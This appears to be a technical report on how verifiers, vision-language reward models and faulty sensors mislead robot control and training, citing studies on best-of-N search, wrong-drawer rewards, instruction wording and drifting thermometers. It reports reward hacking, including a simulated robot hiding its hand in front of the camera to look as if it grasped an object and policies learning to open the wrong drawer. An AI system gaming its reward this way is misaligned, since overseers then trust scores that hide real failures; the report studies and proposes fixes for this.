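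One kind of error shifted the predicted positions of objects at random, typically by about 10 centimeters in each direction. With 75 candidates, these shifts largely determined which action was chosen, and the chosen actions had an average predicted reward of 0.190 but an actual reward of 0.020. The robot completed 44.5% of tasks safely, barely more than the 43.8% it completed without selection. With a perfect verifier, it completed 49.8%.

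Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised safe completion slightly, to 47.0%, but it made results worse in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving human hands, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly to commands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence, but the decline in this group persisted when they ran more repetitions.

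In another test, the selector could choose only candidates that the verifier predicted to be safe. It still chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates, and at 161 with 75 candidates. A larger set contains more actions that look safe because of a prediction error, and a check that uses the same predictions can't remove them.

Choosing candidates at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores, helped somewhat. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, this raised safe completion with 75 candidates from 48.7% to 53.0%. With random position errors, the improvement was only about one percentage point. Adjusting the weights of safety and task progress gave mixed results. For the position errors, the fitting procedure, which maximized the average combined reward, set the safety weight to zero because the safety predictions were so unreliable. Task completion rose a little,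 and so did the number of violations.

Research on language models suggests separating the number of candidates from the strength of the search. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-*N* gets worse at large *N* if the reward model's error stays the same. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds a setting that limits how far the selection can move from the original model's behavior, so that more candidates no longer make the result worse.

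### Tests on physical robots

In tests on real robots, choosing among a few candidate actions with a well-trained scorer has worked well. Every scorer was learned and ranked the actions at each decision.

| Study | Candidates | Trials per method | Success without selection | Success with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) | 2 | 150 | 44.7% | 67.3% |
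| Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeQ* | 8 | 96 | 35.4% | 66.7% |
| Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiVeR* | 16 | 96 | 58.3% | 71.9% |

These results are consistent with the simulations because the robots search far less. In the measure used for the bound, choosing the better of two candidates is a distance of 1, the same as using the best half of 256 plans. The distance is 2.6 for the best of 8, 3.9 for the best of 16, and 16 for the best of 256.

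The quality of the scorer still made a large difference. Singh and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on putting a shirt on a hanger. The base policy succeeded in 10 of 24 trials, and adding their full scorer raised this to 22. Without the scorer's pretraining on robot data, the robot succeeded in only 8 trials. With a scorer trained to predict success on the whole task instead of the current step, it succeeded in 9. Neither of these scorers improved on the base policy, but a difference of one or two trials is too small to show that they made the robot's performance worse.

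Park and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions, but only in simulation. With one of their two base policies, the success rate rose steadily from 84.0% with 4 candidates to 89.3% with 32. They had trained their scorer on successful and failed attempts by the same policy that proposed the actions, and gave extra weight to moments when the policy's proposals differed most. More search may have kept helping because the scorer was trained on the kind of choices it later had to make.

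None of these teams increased the number of candidates on a physical robot until performance declined. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and identifies three ways researchers check them: measuring agreement with human labels, measuring the performance of policies trained with them, and deliberately searching for errors. According to Khattar and colleagues, the survey says researchers have largely not explored how far a robot can optimize against a verifier. To test on hardware what Bakshi and Bose found in simulation, a team would have to keep the robot, policy and scorer the same and change only the strength of the search.

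## How camera-based reward models credit the wrong behavior

The scorers in Bakshi and Bose's simulations were small networks, each trained for a single task. Robotics teams increasingly use large vision-language models instead, because one model can score many tasks from camera images and a written instruction. These models are too slow for most control loops, so teams mainly use them to train policies that later run without a scorer. Experiments from 2026 show three ways these models mislead training: they credit the right action on the wrong object, change their scores with the wording of the instruction, and report success before the task is finished.

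### From video to a score

RoboReward's single grade for an attempt depends on how well the final state matches the instruction:

- 1: no relevant change
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but with a major requirement violated
- 4: a single minor requirement missing
- 5: every requirement met

*RoboReward* adopts grades after a comparison in simulation. Policies trained on learned progress scores improved almost as fast as those trained on the true success signal, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no success label did much worse.

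Public collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so the RoboReward team had to create examples of failure. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot counts as a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a failure if it was to clean the pot. The other method ends the video when the task is half done. The two methods brought the training set to 45,072 graded examples. Without them, the smaller of the two RoboReward models had an average error of 1.45 grades, up from 0.85.

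Robometer takes eight frames from the video so far and scores each one using only the instruction and the frames up to that point. For each frame, the network assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress between 0 and 1, and the mean of that distribution is the progress score. The network also estimates the probability of success separately. Liang and colleagues trained that estimate on frames that clearly came before or after completion and left out the ambiguous ones in between.

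### The developers' own tests

The RoboReward team tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings whose grades people had checked. The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 grades. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, averaged 0.91. Accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. On recordings from one two-armed robot, the larger RoboReward model was off by an average of 1.39 grades.

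The team then used three different rewards to train a physical WidowX arm, each given once at the end of an attempt.

| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials. RoboReward was good enough to train on, but a person watching the robot still gave a better reward, especially on the towel task.

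Liang and colleagues measured whether a model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the correct order, Robometer scored 0.64 on recordings from new scenes, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels scored 0.31. Adding comparisons between whole videos raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64.

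Physical experiments compared two reward models, Robometer and RoboReward. In one task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Training with Robometer raised success to 85%, while training with RoboReward reached only 55%. During training, RoboReward gave 6 correct success signals and 45 false ones, often because the robot had moved an object other than the bowl. Robometer gave 18 correct signals and no false ones. In a second task, the robot had to put corn into a pot and then put on the lid. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the corn landed beside the pot, and success stayed at 20%. Training with Robometer raised it to 70%.

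Robometer therefore seemed to have solved the problem of crediting the wrong object. In October 2026, the CriticHack study by Luo and colleagues tested it on a cabinet with similar-looking drawers.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The robot's instruction was "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the requested action on a different object. Here, that meant pulling the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out without completing the task. The simulator measured how far each drawer was open, but Robometer had no access to these measurements.

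Luo and colleagues started from a policy copied from demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2% of 512 simulated test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The policy made 5,040 attempts in each training run, and the reward for each was Robometer's success probability for the last frame. Control runs used a hand-written reward, the measured opening of the middle drawer.

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
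|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Measured drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Every run with a learned reward increased both outcomes. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in all rows, so the reward must have caused the difference. Three more runs with Robometer and three with the measured opening gave a similar result.

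The published recipe, which Liang and colleagues had used on their physical arm, adds Robometer's progress score at every step and ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer recordings, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The clean record on the bowl task evidently did not extend to objects that differ mainly in position.

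The team then ran the trained policies unchanged on a physical Franka arm, without a scorer. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with measured drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The rise in success after training with Robometer is less certain because its interval includes zero.

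Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the true return counts. If it counts only successes, it rose, and this is not reward hacking. But most owners would also mind the robot opening the wrong drawer. In 120 trials, the policies trained with Robometer produced 8 more successes and 19 more wrong-object failures than the base policy. If each wrong-object failure subtracts more than about 0.4 times what a success adds, training with Robometer lowered the true return.

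### Why the usual checks passed

Before they trust a reward model, engineers commonly check whether it separates successes from failures and whether success rises during training. Success did rise here, so the second check passed.

For the first, they can use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the base policy's attempts, Robometer reached 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, it reached only 0.539, and against all other failures 0.914. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, which is 17%, so

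$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85$$

Most failed attempts achieved very little, and Robometer easily gave those a low score. They hid its near-chance performance on the wrong drawer.

With another starting policy, which had already been exposed to both reward models in training, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes. Its AUROC was 0.372 for separating successes from wrong-object failures, but 0.813 for separating successes from all failures.

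To test how much the instruction affected the score, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every kind of drawer video scored close to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while videos of it opening the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's score depended on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward showed the same weakness.

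### Which outcomes training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule that needs only the base policy's attempts and their scores. Suppose training maximizes the average score *r* minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

This is the objective behind MPPI's exponential weights, with the base policy in place of equal weights. The best policy multiplies the probability of each possible attempt by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If *p*₀(*c*) is the share of attempts that originally ended in outcome *c*, its new share is

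$$p(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r/\lambda} \mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right]}$$

Weak optimization means a large λ. The exponential is then approximately 1 + *r*/λ, and the formula simplifies to

$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]}{\lambda}\right)$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its average score is compared with the average over all attempts.

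The last column of the following table shows the result of the exact formula with λ = 1, assuming for simplicity that every attempt receives the average score for its outcome. The average for other failures follows from the remaining figures.

| Outcome | Original share | Average score | Difference from overall average (0.32) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 23.2% |
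| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 58.5% |

Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, as they should. Training still makes both more common, because most of the attempts they replace score far lower. Training with a reward model can therefore make a harmful outcome more common even when the model ranks every outcome correctly.

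Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation with the individual scores and chose λ to match the rise in score during training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, the average increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula may have predicted too few wrong-object failures because it can only change how often existing behavior occurs, while real training also produces new behavior.

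Under strong optimization, a reward model's highest scores matter more than its averages. A restricted form of training was also tested, which kept the policy fixed and learned only which of 24 noise patterns to feed into it. In one such run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. This is reward hacking even if only successes count, and it resembles the damage from hard search at decision time.

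### Stacking the wrong cube

Luo and colleagues made some of their drawer predictions only after training, but they also tested the rule on a new simulated task, where they fixed every prediction in advance. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The base policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the team swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the one that was now in the position it most often picked from. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the red cube, so the relevant comparison was between the average scores for the two outcomes.

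Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second of the two positions when the decoy was red and nearly identical. It gave a blue decoy low scores in either position.

| Target's position | Decoy | Average score, decoy stacks | Average score, target stacks | Predicted rise in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Similar red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
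| Second | Similar red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Similar red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held, with three training runs in each setting. In the first setting, training on the true outcome eliminated decoy stacks, so the task did not cause the problem. In the other two, using Robometer as the reward raised success to 88% and 84%.

In the second setting, decoy stacks scored 0.52, above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. An engineer who compared them with all attempts, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted a rise. The rule's accuracy depends on how well the engineer knows which outcomes replace each other. The team had to study the base policy's behavior to learn this.

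### A check before training and a repair

Engineers can use this rule to test a reward model before training. They let the base policy make a few hundred attempts, label each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The labels come from the simulator or, for a physical robot, can come from a person watching the videos. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for each check, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

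The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and seven of these predictions were made before training. It also flagged a problem in video from the physical arm, where the base policy's wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 across all its attempts. However, it can flag only failures that the base policy already commits and that someone has thought to label.

Stopping training earlier doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures rose from the first checkpoint on. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction didn't solve it either, because the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

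Their repair changes the images instead. After each simulated attempt, the software moves every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, renders the eight frames again, and has Robometer score the new frames. If the robot opened only the upper drawer when the instruction named another, the upper drawer looks closed in the new frames. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged about 0.6.

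Training on this corrected score raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the measured drawer opening. In the stacking setting where decoy stacks had reached 69%, it eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

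Two control experiments support the explanation. In the first, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem. The second used a simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm. The base policy had succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts but had nudged another drawer in 85 of those 88, so nearly all of its successes earned no reward. Training with this rule reduced successes to 25 of 512.

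The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it cannot correct scores for recordings from a physical robot. It could also fail when a robot has to move an unnamed object out of the way, because putting the object back might hide the target or produce an impossible picture. A small classifier trained on 384 labeled attempts also worked. When used as the reward for the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but engineers need new labels for every task.

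### The same video in different words

Reward models can also be too sensitive to how an instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's video fixed and changed only the wording of the instruction. In one example, a model graded the same video 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

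The benchmark contains 2,390 test cases and 21,673 rephrased instructions. Some use synonyms, some change the sentence structure, and some describe the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse. Three language models checked each version, and the team discarded it if any model found a difference in meaning. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 versions that human readers rejected.

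The team counted a contradiction when different wordings led a model to give the same video both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing grade (4 or 5).

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action changed to end state or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3% | 10% | 11% |
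| RoboReward, smaller model | 3% | 7% | 9% |

Neither a larger model nor explicit reasoning reliably helped. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL contradicted itself more often than the 32-billion-parameter version. Jeung and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to train reward models on robot recordings with progress labels, as the RoboReward team did. Their comparison probably favors RoboReward, since the test videos come from the same collections as its training data. Newer general-purpose models may also do better than those in the table.

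Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average errors, those with fewer of these contradictions picked better attempts. Using one wording throughout a training run avoids conflicting scores, but the outcome may then depend on which wording the engineer happened to choose.

### Success signals that come too early

A badly worded instruction can prevent a policy from learning its task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to assemble a nut, using a general-purpose vision-language model whose only output was whether the task was complete. The model often labeled the task complete when the arm had only picked up the nut. The policy collected more reward as training went on, but it did not complete the task in any of five runs.

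The rule from the drawer experiments helps explain this. Suppose a policy assembles the nut in 1% of attempts and only lifts it in 20%, and the reward model scores both outcomes 1 and everything else 0. Reweighting the attempts by score multiplies both shares by the same factor, so lifting stays 20 times as common as assembling. Even the strongest optimization can raise the success rate to only 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

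Gumbsch and colleagues fix the score by rewriting the instruction, which turns the models' sensitivity to wording into an advantage. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The software cuts every demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames, so a few demonstrations yield many examples of unfinished and finished work. A second vision-language model looks at clips that the first one misjudged and proposes a new instruction. The software keeps the proposal if it improves the following objective, and repeats the process 100 times:

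$$\text{share of unfinished clips judged correctly} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips judged correctly}$$

The small weight heavily penalizes false success signals. An instruction that makes the model always answer "not complete" scores 1.00, the same as one that makes it recognize every finished clip but misjudge 1% of the unfinished ones. To avoid ending up with an instruction that never gives a reward, the team runs the search several times from different starting points and keeps the best result.

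The instruction then stays fixed, so the method adds no computing time during training. Across several simulated tasks, policies trained with Demo2Reward consistently outperformed those trained with other vision-language rewards that use few or no examples. Demo2Reward also provided the reward for training a physical Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. But all its clips come from successful demonstrations, so they show unfinished attempts at the right task and probably no wrong-object failures. A reward model using an instruction tuned on these clips could still reward a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

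### Choosing actions live

Liang and colleagues also tried Robometer inside the control loop with DreamZero, a world model that generates a short video of the future and the 24 robot actions that would produce it. A physical Franka arm had to put an ice cream cone on a pink plate among plates of other colors. DreamZero alone usually chose the wrong plate and succeeded in 20% of trials. When it generated six futures and the arm carried out the actions for the one with the highest Robometer progress score, success rose to 70%.

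Here, the scorer corrected wrong-object failures instead of encouraging them. The plates differed in color, which may be easier for the model to match to an instruction than a drawer's position. The evidence is thin, with only ten trials, and choosing among six futures is a weak search.

A complete attempt lasted about three minutes. Each decision took about 28 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, for actions covering 1.6 seconds of predicted video. The world model used most of that time. Robometer needed 0.6 to 1 second, which would still be far too slow for a controller that issues several commands per second.

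A reward model could also detect failures as a robot works. Liang and colleagues tested this on 100 recorded attempts, raising an alarm when Robometer's progress score fell over a short stretch of video. Averaged over seven tasks, the method caught 77% of failures but raised a false alarm on 30% of successes. Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness, so it may miss a problem with either until the effects become visible, and a hand that only appears to hold an object can look like success.

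## What sensor errors do to the score

The reward model that credited the wrong drawer had accurate pictures but scored them incorrectly. Even a reward model that scores accurate data perfectly can fail if a camera or thermometer gives it wrong readings. Improving the reward model doesn't fix this, and the controller's logs may not reveal the error because they come from the same sensors.

### Rankings, limits and hidden outcomes

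A controller usually reads its sensors once per control period and predicts every candidate plan from that reading, so all candidates share any error in it. An error that adds the same amount to every score changes neither the ranking nor the error spread. But a limit check compares each candidate with a fixed number, so the full shared error enters every comparison.

A sensor error that shifts every predicted temperature equally can shift the plans' scores by different amounts and change their ranking. Suppose a heating controller prefers plans that bring a room close to 21°C, and its thermometer reads 1 degree low. Three plans would bring the room to 20, 21 and 22°C. The controller predicts 19, 20 and 21°C, so it picks the third plan, which heats the room to 22°C. If it scored plans only by energy use, the same error would not change the ranking.

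| Sensor error | Ranking of candidates | Limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Can swap close candidates at one step | Causes occasional violations | Blurs single results, but averages out |
| Constant bias | Changes if the score aims at a target value | Move by the size of the bias | Hides a deviation of the same size |
| Slow drift | Changes as with a bias, but more each month | Move gradually | Hides a growing deviation |
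| Blocked view | Can favor plans that end out of sight | Cannot apply to what the sensor misses | Hides it completely |
| Coarse resolution | Ties candidates that differ by less than one step | Shift by up to one step | Hides small changes |
| Sensor in the wrong place | Favors plans that improve the measured spot | Protect the wrong spot | Hides conditions elsewhere |

Noise is the easiest sensor error to handle because averaging reduces it. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of only 0.05 degrees. Averaging does not remove a constant error, so if a thermometer reads 1 degree low, the average of its readings will also be about 1 degree low.

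### A thermometer that reads 1 degree low

Suppose a cooling plant has to keep a building at or below 24°C with as little power as possible. Its controller compares four settings.

| Setting | Power | True temperature | Thermometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 kW | 23°C | 22°C |
| B | 92 kW | 24°C | 23°C |
| C | 84 kW | 25°C | 24°C |
| D | 76 kW | 26°C | 25°C |

If the thermometer were accurate, the controller would choose B, the lowest-power setting that stays within the limit. Because of the sensor error, it chooses C, and the building runs 1 degree too warm. The error shifts the effective temperature limit but leaves the ranking by power correct.

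All the usual checks pass. The reading stays within the limit, and the forecast matches it because the forecasting model was trained on data from the same thermometer. The power meter correctly shows a saving of 8 kW, about 9%, but the saving comes from a warmer building, which only the occupants or a second thermometer could reveal. A thermometer that read 1 degree high would lead the controller to choose setting A, which wastes 8 kW but breaks no limit.

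Tolerances in a reward can add to the effect of sensor errors. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a hand-written reward for training controllers of heating and cooling valves. It gives no comfort penalty when a room is less than 0.5°C from its target, and the full penalty at 2°C. If the sensor reads 1°C too low, a room could be almost 1.5°C too warm without any penalty, and would have to be 3°C too warm to incur the full one.

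### Seeking out the faulty reading

Errors that occur only in certain situations are worse than the uniform bias in this example, because an optimizer can steer toward those situations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward. The robot then stands in the shower instead of working.

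Their model adds one element to the usual description of states, actions and rewards. A corruption function *C* turns the true reward *R* of each state *s* into the reward that the robot observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

The function leaves the true reward unchanged in most states, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. The model applies to both hand-written and learned rewards, and it also covers software bugs and misread human behavior. Another example is the simulated robot that went to the spot where all its tomatoes looked watered.

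A few faulty states can mislead a program that looks for the highest reading, even when the readings are almost perfectly accurate on average. If 999 of 1,000 states have correct readings of at most 0.9 and one useless state reads 1, the program will end up in the useless state.

Without any assumption about the errors, no program can do well. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward *R* is replaced by 1 − *R* and the sensor reverses the change. Both worlds produce identical readings, so a program behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. For the shower robot, the shower reward might be false, but so might the reward for baking a cake.

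Everitt and colleagues therefore simplify the problem by assuming that only a few states are faulty, that good states are plentiful, and that the robot can reach any state and stay there. They also consider a more careful program that treats the readings as evidence and maximizes its best estimate of the true reward. In the worst case, even this program does almost as badly as possible. With 100 potentially faulty states, it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

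The proof needs only two faulty states. After visiting every state, the careful program settles on the one with the highest reading. But the same readings could come from a world where that state is the worst and the state with the lowest reading is the best, so the program can't use the data to tell which world it is in. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often this would happen to a real robot.

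More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the robot learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, through the sensor that fails there. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing". The sensor reads 1 in the shower however many times the robot visits.

### A hand in front of the camera

People who judge a robot through a camera can also misjudge what it is doing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Its reward was learned from people's comparisons of video clips, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

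The reward model had learned to match people's judgments, but those people couldn't judge depth from the picture. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would probably have repeated the mistake. Held-out accuracy would not have exposed it, because the held-out labels would also have come from people looking at the same picture.

OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth from the clips. A second camera at the side could do the same for a physical robot, as long as the hand can't block both views at once.

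### Richer data and random choice

Everitt and colleagues show when additional information is enough. Suppose the robot can learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most *q* states corrupt what the robot observes, it can determine the true reward of a state in either of two ways:

- It observes the state from at least one place that is known to be reliable.
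- It observes the state from more than 2*q* places and takes a majority vote.

With one faulty place, three observations suffice, because the two correct ones outvote the wrong one.

In an example with two states, A and B, each state is worth 0 or 1, and at most one has a faulty sensor. A robot that reads 0 in A and 1 in B can't tell whether both readings are right, A is really worth 1, or B is really worth 0. If it can observe both rewards from each state and gets the same answer both times, the readings must be right, because at least one state's sensor works.

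Whether a sensor fault affects a source of information depends on how that information reaches the robot. A careful human evaluation in a laboratory with tested sensors can avoid the fault. The robot may not avoid it by watching a person act nearby, because it sees that person through its own sensors and could misread the action where they fail.

When no better information is available, random choice can limit the damage. Instead of going to the state with the highest reading, the robot picks at random among all states whose reading exceeds a threshold. This is called quantilization. If *q* of *n* states are faulty and good states are plentiful, the best threshold is 1 − √(*q*/*n*), and the average loss per step is at most

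$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

With one faulty state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states lie above it, so the chance of picking the faulty one is at most about 3%, and the loss is at most 0.06. With one faulty state in 25, the loss can reach 0.36.

Everitt and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid, where programs learned from hand-written rewards as they moved. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

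| Method | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning (Q-learning) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random actions, weighted by estimated value | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Random choice of tile, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random choice of tile, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With standard learning, the observed reward averaged about 0.92 in every setting, but the true reward was almost zero. Choosing a tile at random did far better when there were several good tiles, but results varied widely between runs because an unlucky run could still settle on the faulty tile. It hardly helped when there was one good tile and a high threshold. The guarantee doesn't apply to this grid because most of the tiles are poor.

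The second row shows that random choice does not always protect against a faulty state. If many actions lead to that state, a random action will probably lead there too. The same could happen to a planner that averages many random plans. If 200 of its 256 plans end in the same blind spot, they can dominate the average at any temperature. Random choice helps only if it spreads over plans whose scores come from different places.

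The general version of quantilization requires the value of every possible policy, so Everitt and colleagues consider it impractical. Their model also assumes that the robot always identifies its state correctly and that the sensor's errors never change. In a physical plant, the controller may use the faulty thermometer to identify the state, and the thermometer's error may grow from month to month.

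### Drifting thermometers in a cooling plant

The live trials of BCOOLER, a controller for large cooling plants, show the effects of sensor drift in practice. BCOOLER learned only its forecasts, not its reward, which was metered energy use.

In a plant with several chillers, cold water from each chiller flows into one shared pipe. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared pipe measure nearly the same water, so their readings should agree. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other and found that they often disagreed. Sensors had drifted from their original calibration, and the chiller sensors' readings jumped after recalibration.

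BCOOLER sometimes kept the supply water as warm as its 45°F limit allowed. The limit applied to the reading from the master sensor, a thermometer in the shared supply. A chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so setting that chiller to 45°F produced water that measured 43°F at the master sensor. BCOOLER had learned this difference from past data, so it set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F.

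Luo, Paduraru and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the master sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2°F low, the same command would have sent out water at 47°F, and the limit check would still have passed. The controller can learn from its data how much two sensors' readings differ, but not which sensor is right.

Recalibration creates a new problem for a controller that has learned to compensate for a sensor error. Once a technician corrects the chiller's thermometer, a setting of 47°F produces 47°F water, which is 2°F above the limit. Daily retraining may correct this only slowly, because the older data stay in the training set. Each day adds only about 300 records, and a month of data holds around 10,000.

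In the trials, some sensors also stuck at one value or jumped, and some readings were missing or physically impossible. Some sensors used different units from the limits. For example, a thermometer reading of 10°C (50°F) would pass a maximum of 45°F if the software compared only the numbers. The team recalculated some faulty values or inferred them from other measurements, and dropped the rest from the training data. During operation, automatic checks caught many problems, and the software filled short gaps with recent readings. Other faults were discovered only when engineers watched BCOOLER closely or after the plant had switched back to its old controller.

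### Two thermometers in one house

Sensors can disagree even when none is broken, as happened in a home-heating trial. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a learning controller in an occupied house in Indiana from January 23 to February 23, 2025. Every hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours using a learned model of the house and learned cost weights for temperature deviations and heating power. It first fitted the weights to the behavior of the existing controller, then adjusted them daily to improve a hand-written reward.

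The controller measured the temperature in the duct that carried air back to the heat pump. It could not run the heat pump directly, so it sent the next planned temperature, rounded to half a degree, to the thermostat. The thermostat compared this target with the reading from its own, coarser sensor in a different part of the house. That reading often reached the target, and the thermostat stopped the heating, before the air in the duct was as warm as planned.

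As a result, the house used less energy than the controller predicted, which looks good in a record of energy use. The mismatch between the heating the controller planned and what the heat pump delivered also distorted the learning data. Some parameters of the learned model moved to values that made no physical sense, and by the end the model implied that sunlight cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues think the mismatch may have contributed, along with a lack of variety in the data.

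The team accepted the mismatch because the duct sensor had a finer resolution and better represented the whole house. They suggest modeling the thermostat as a separate layer in future, so that the controller can predict when the thermostat will stop the heating. They also recommend that a controller confirm each new thermostat setting before learning from the result, because it could otherwise learn the wrong thing from a lost command.

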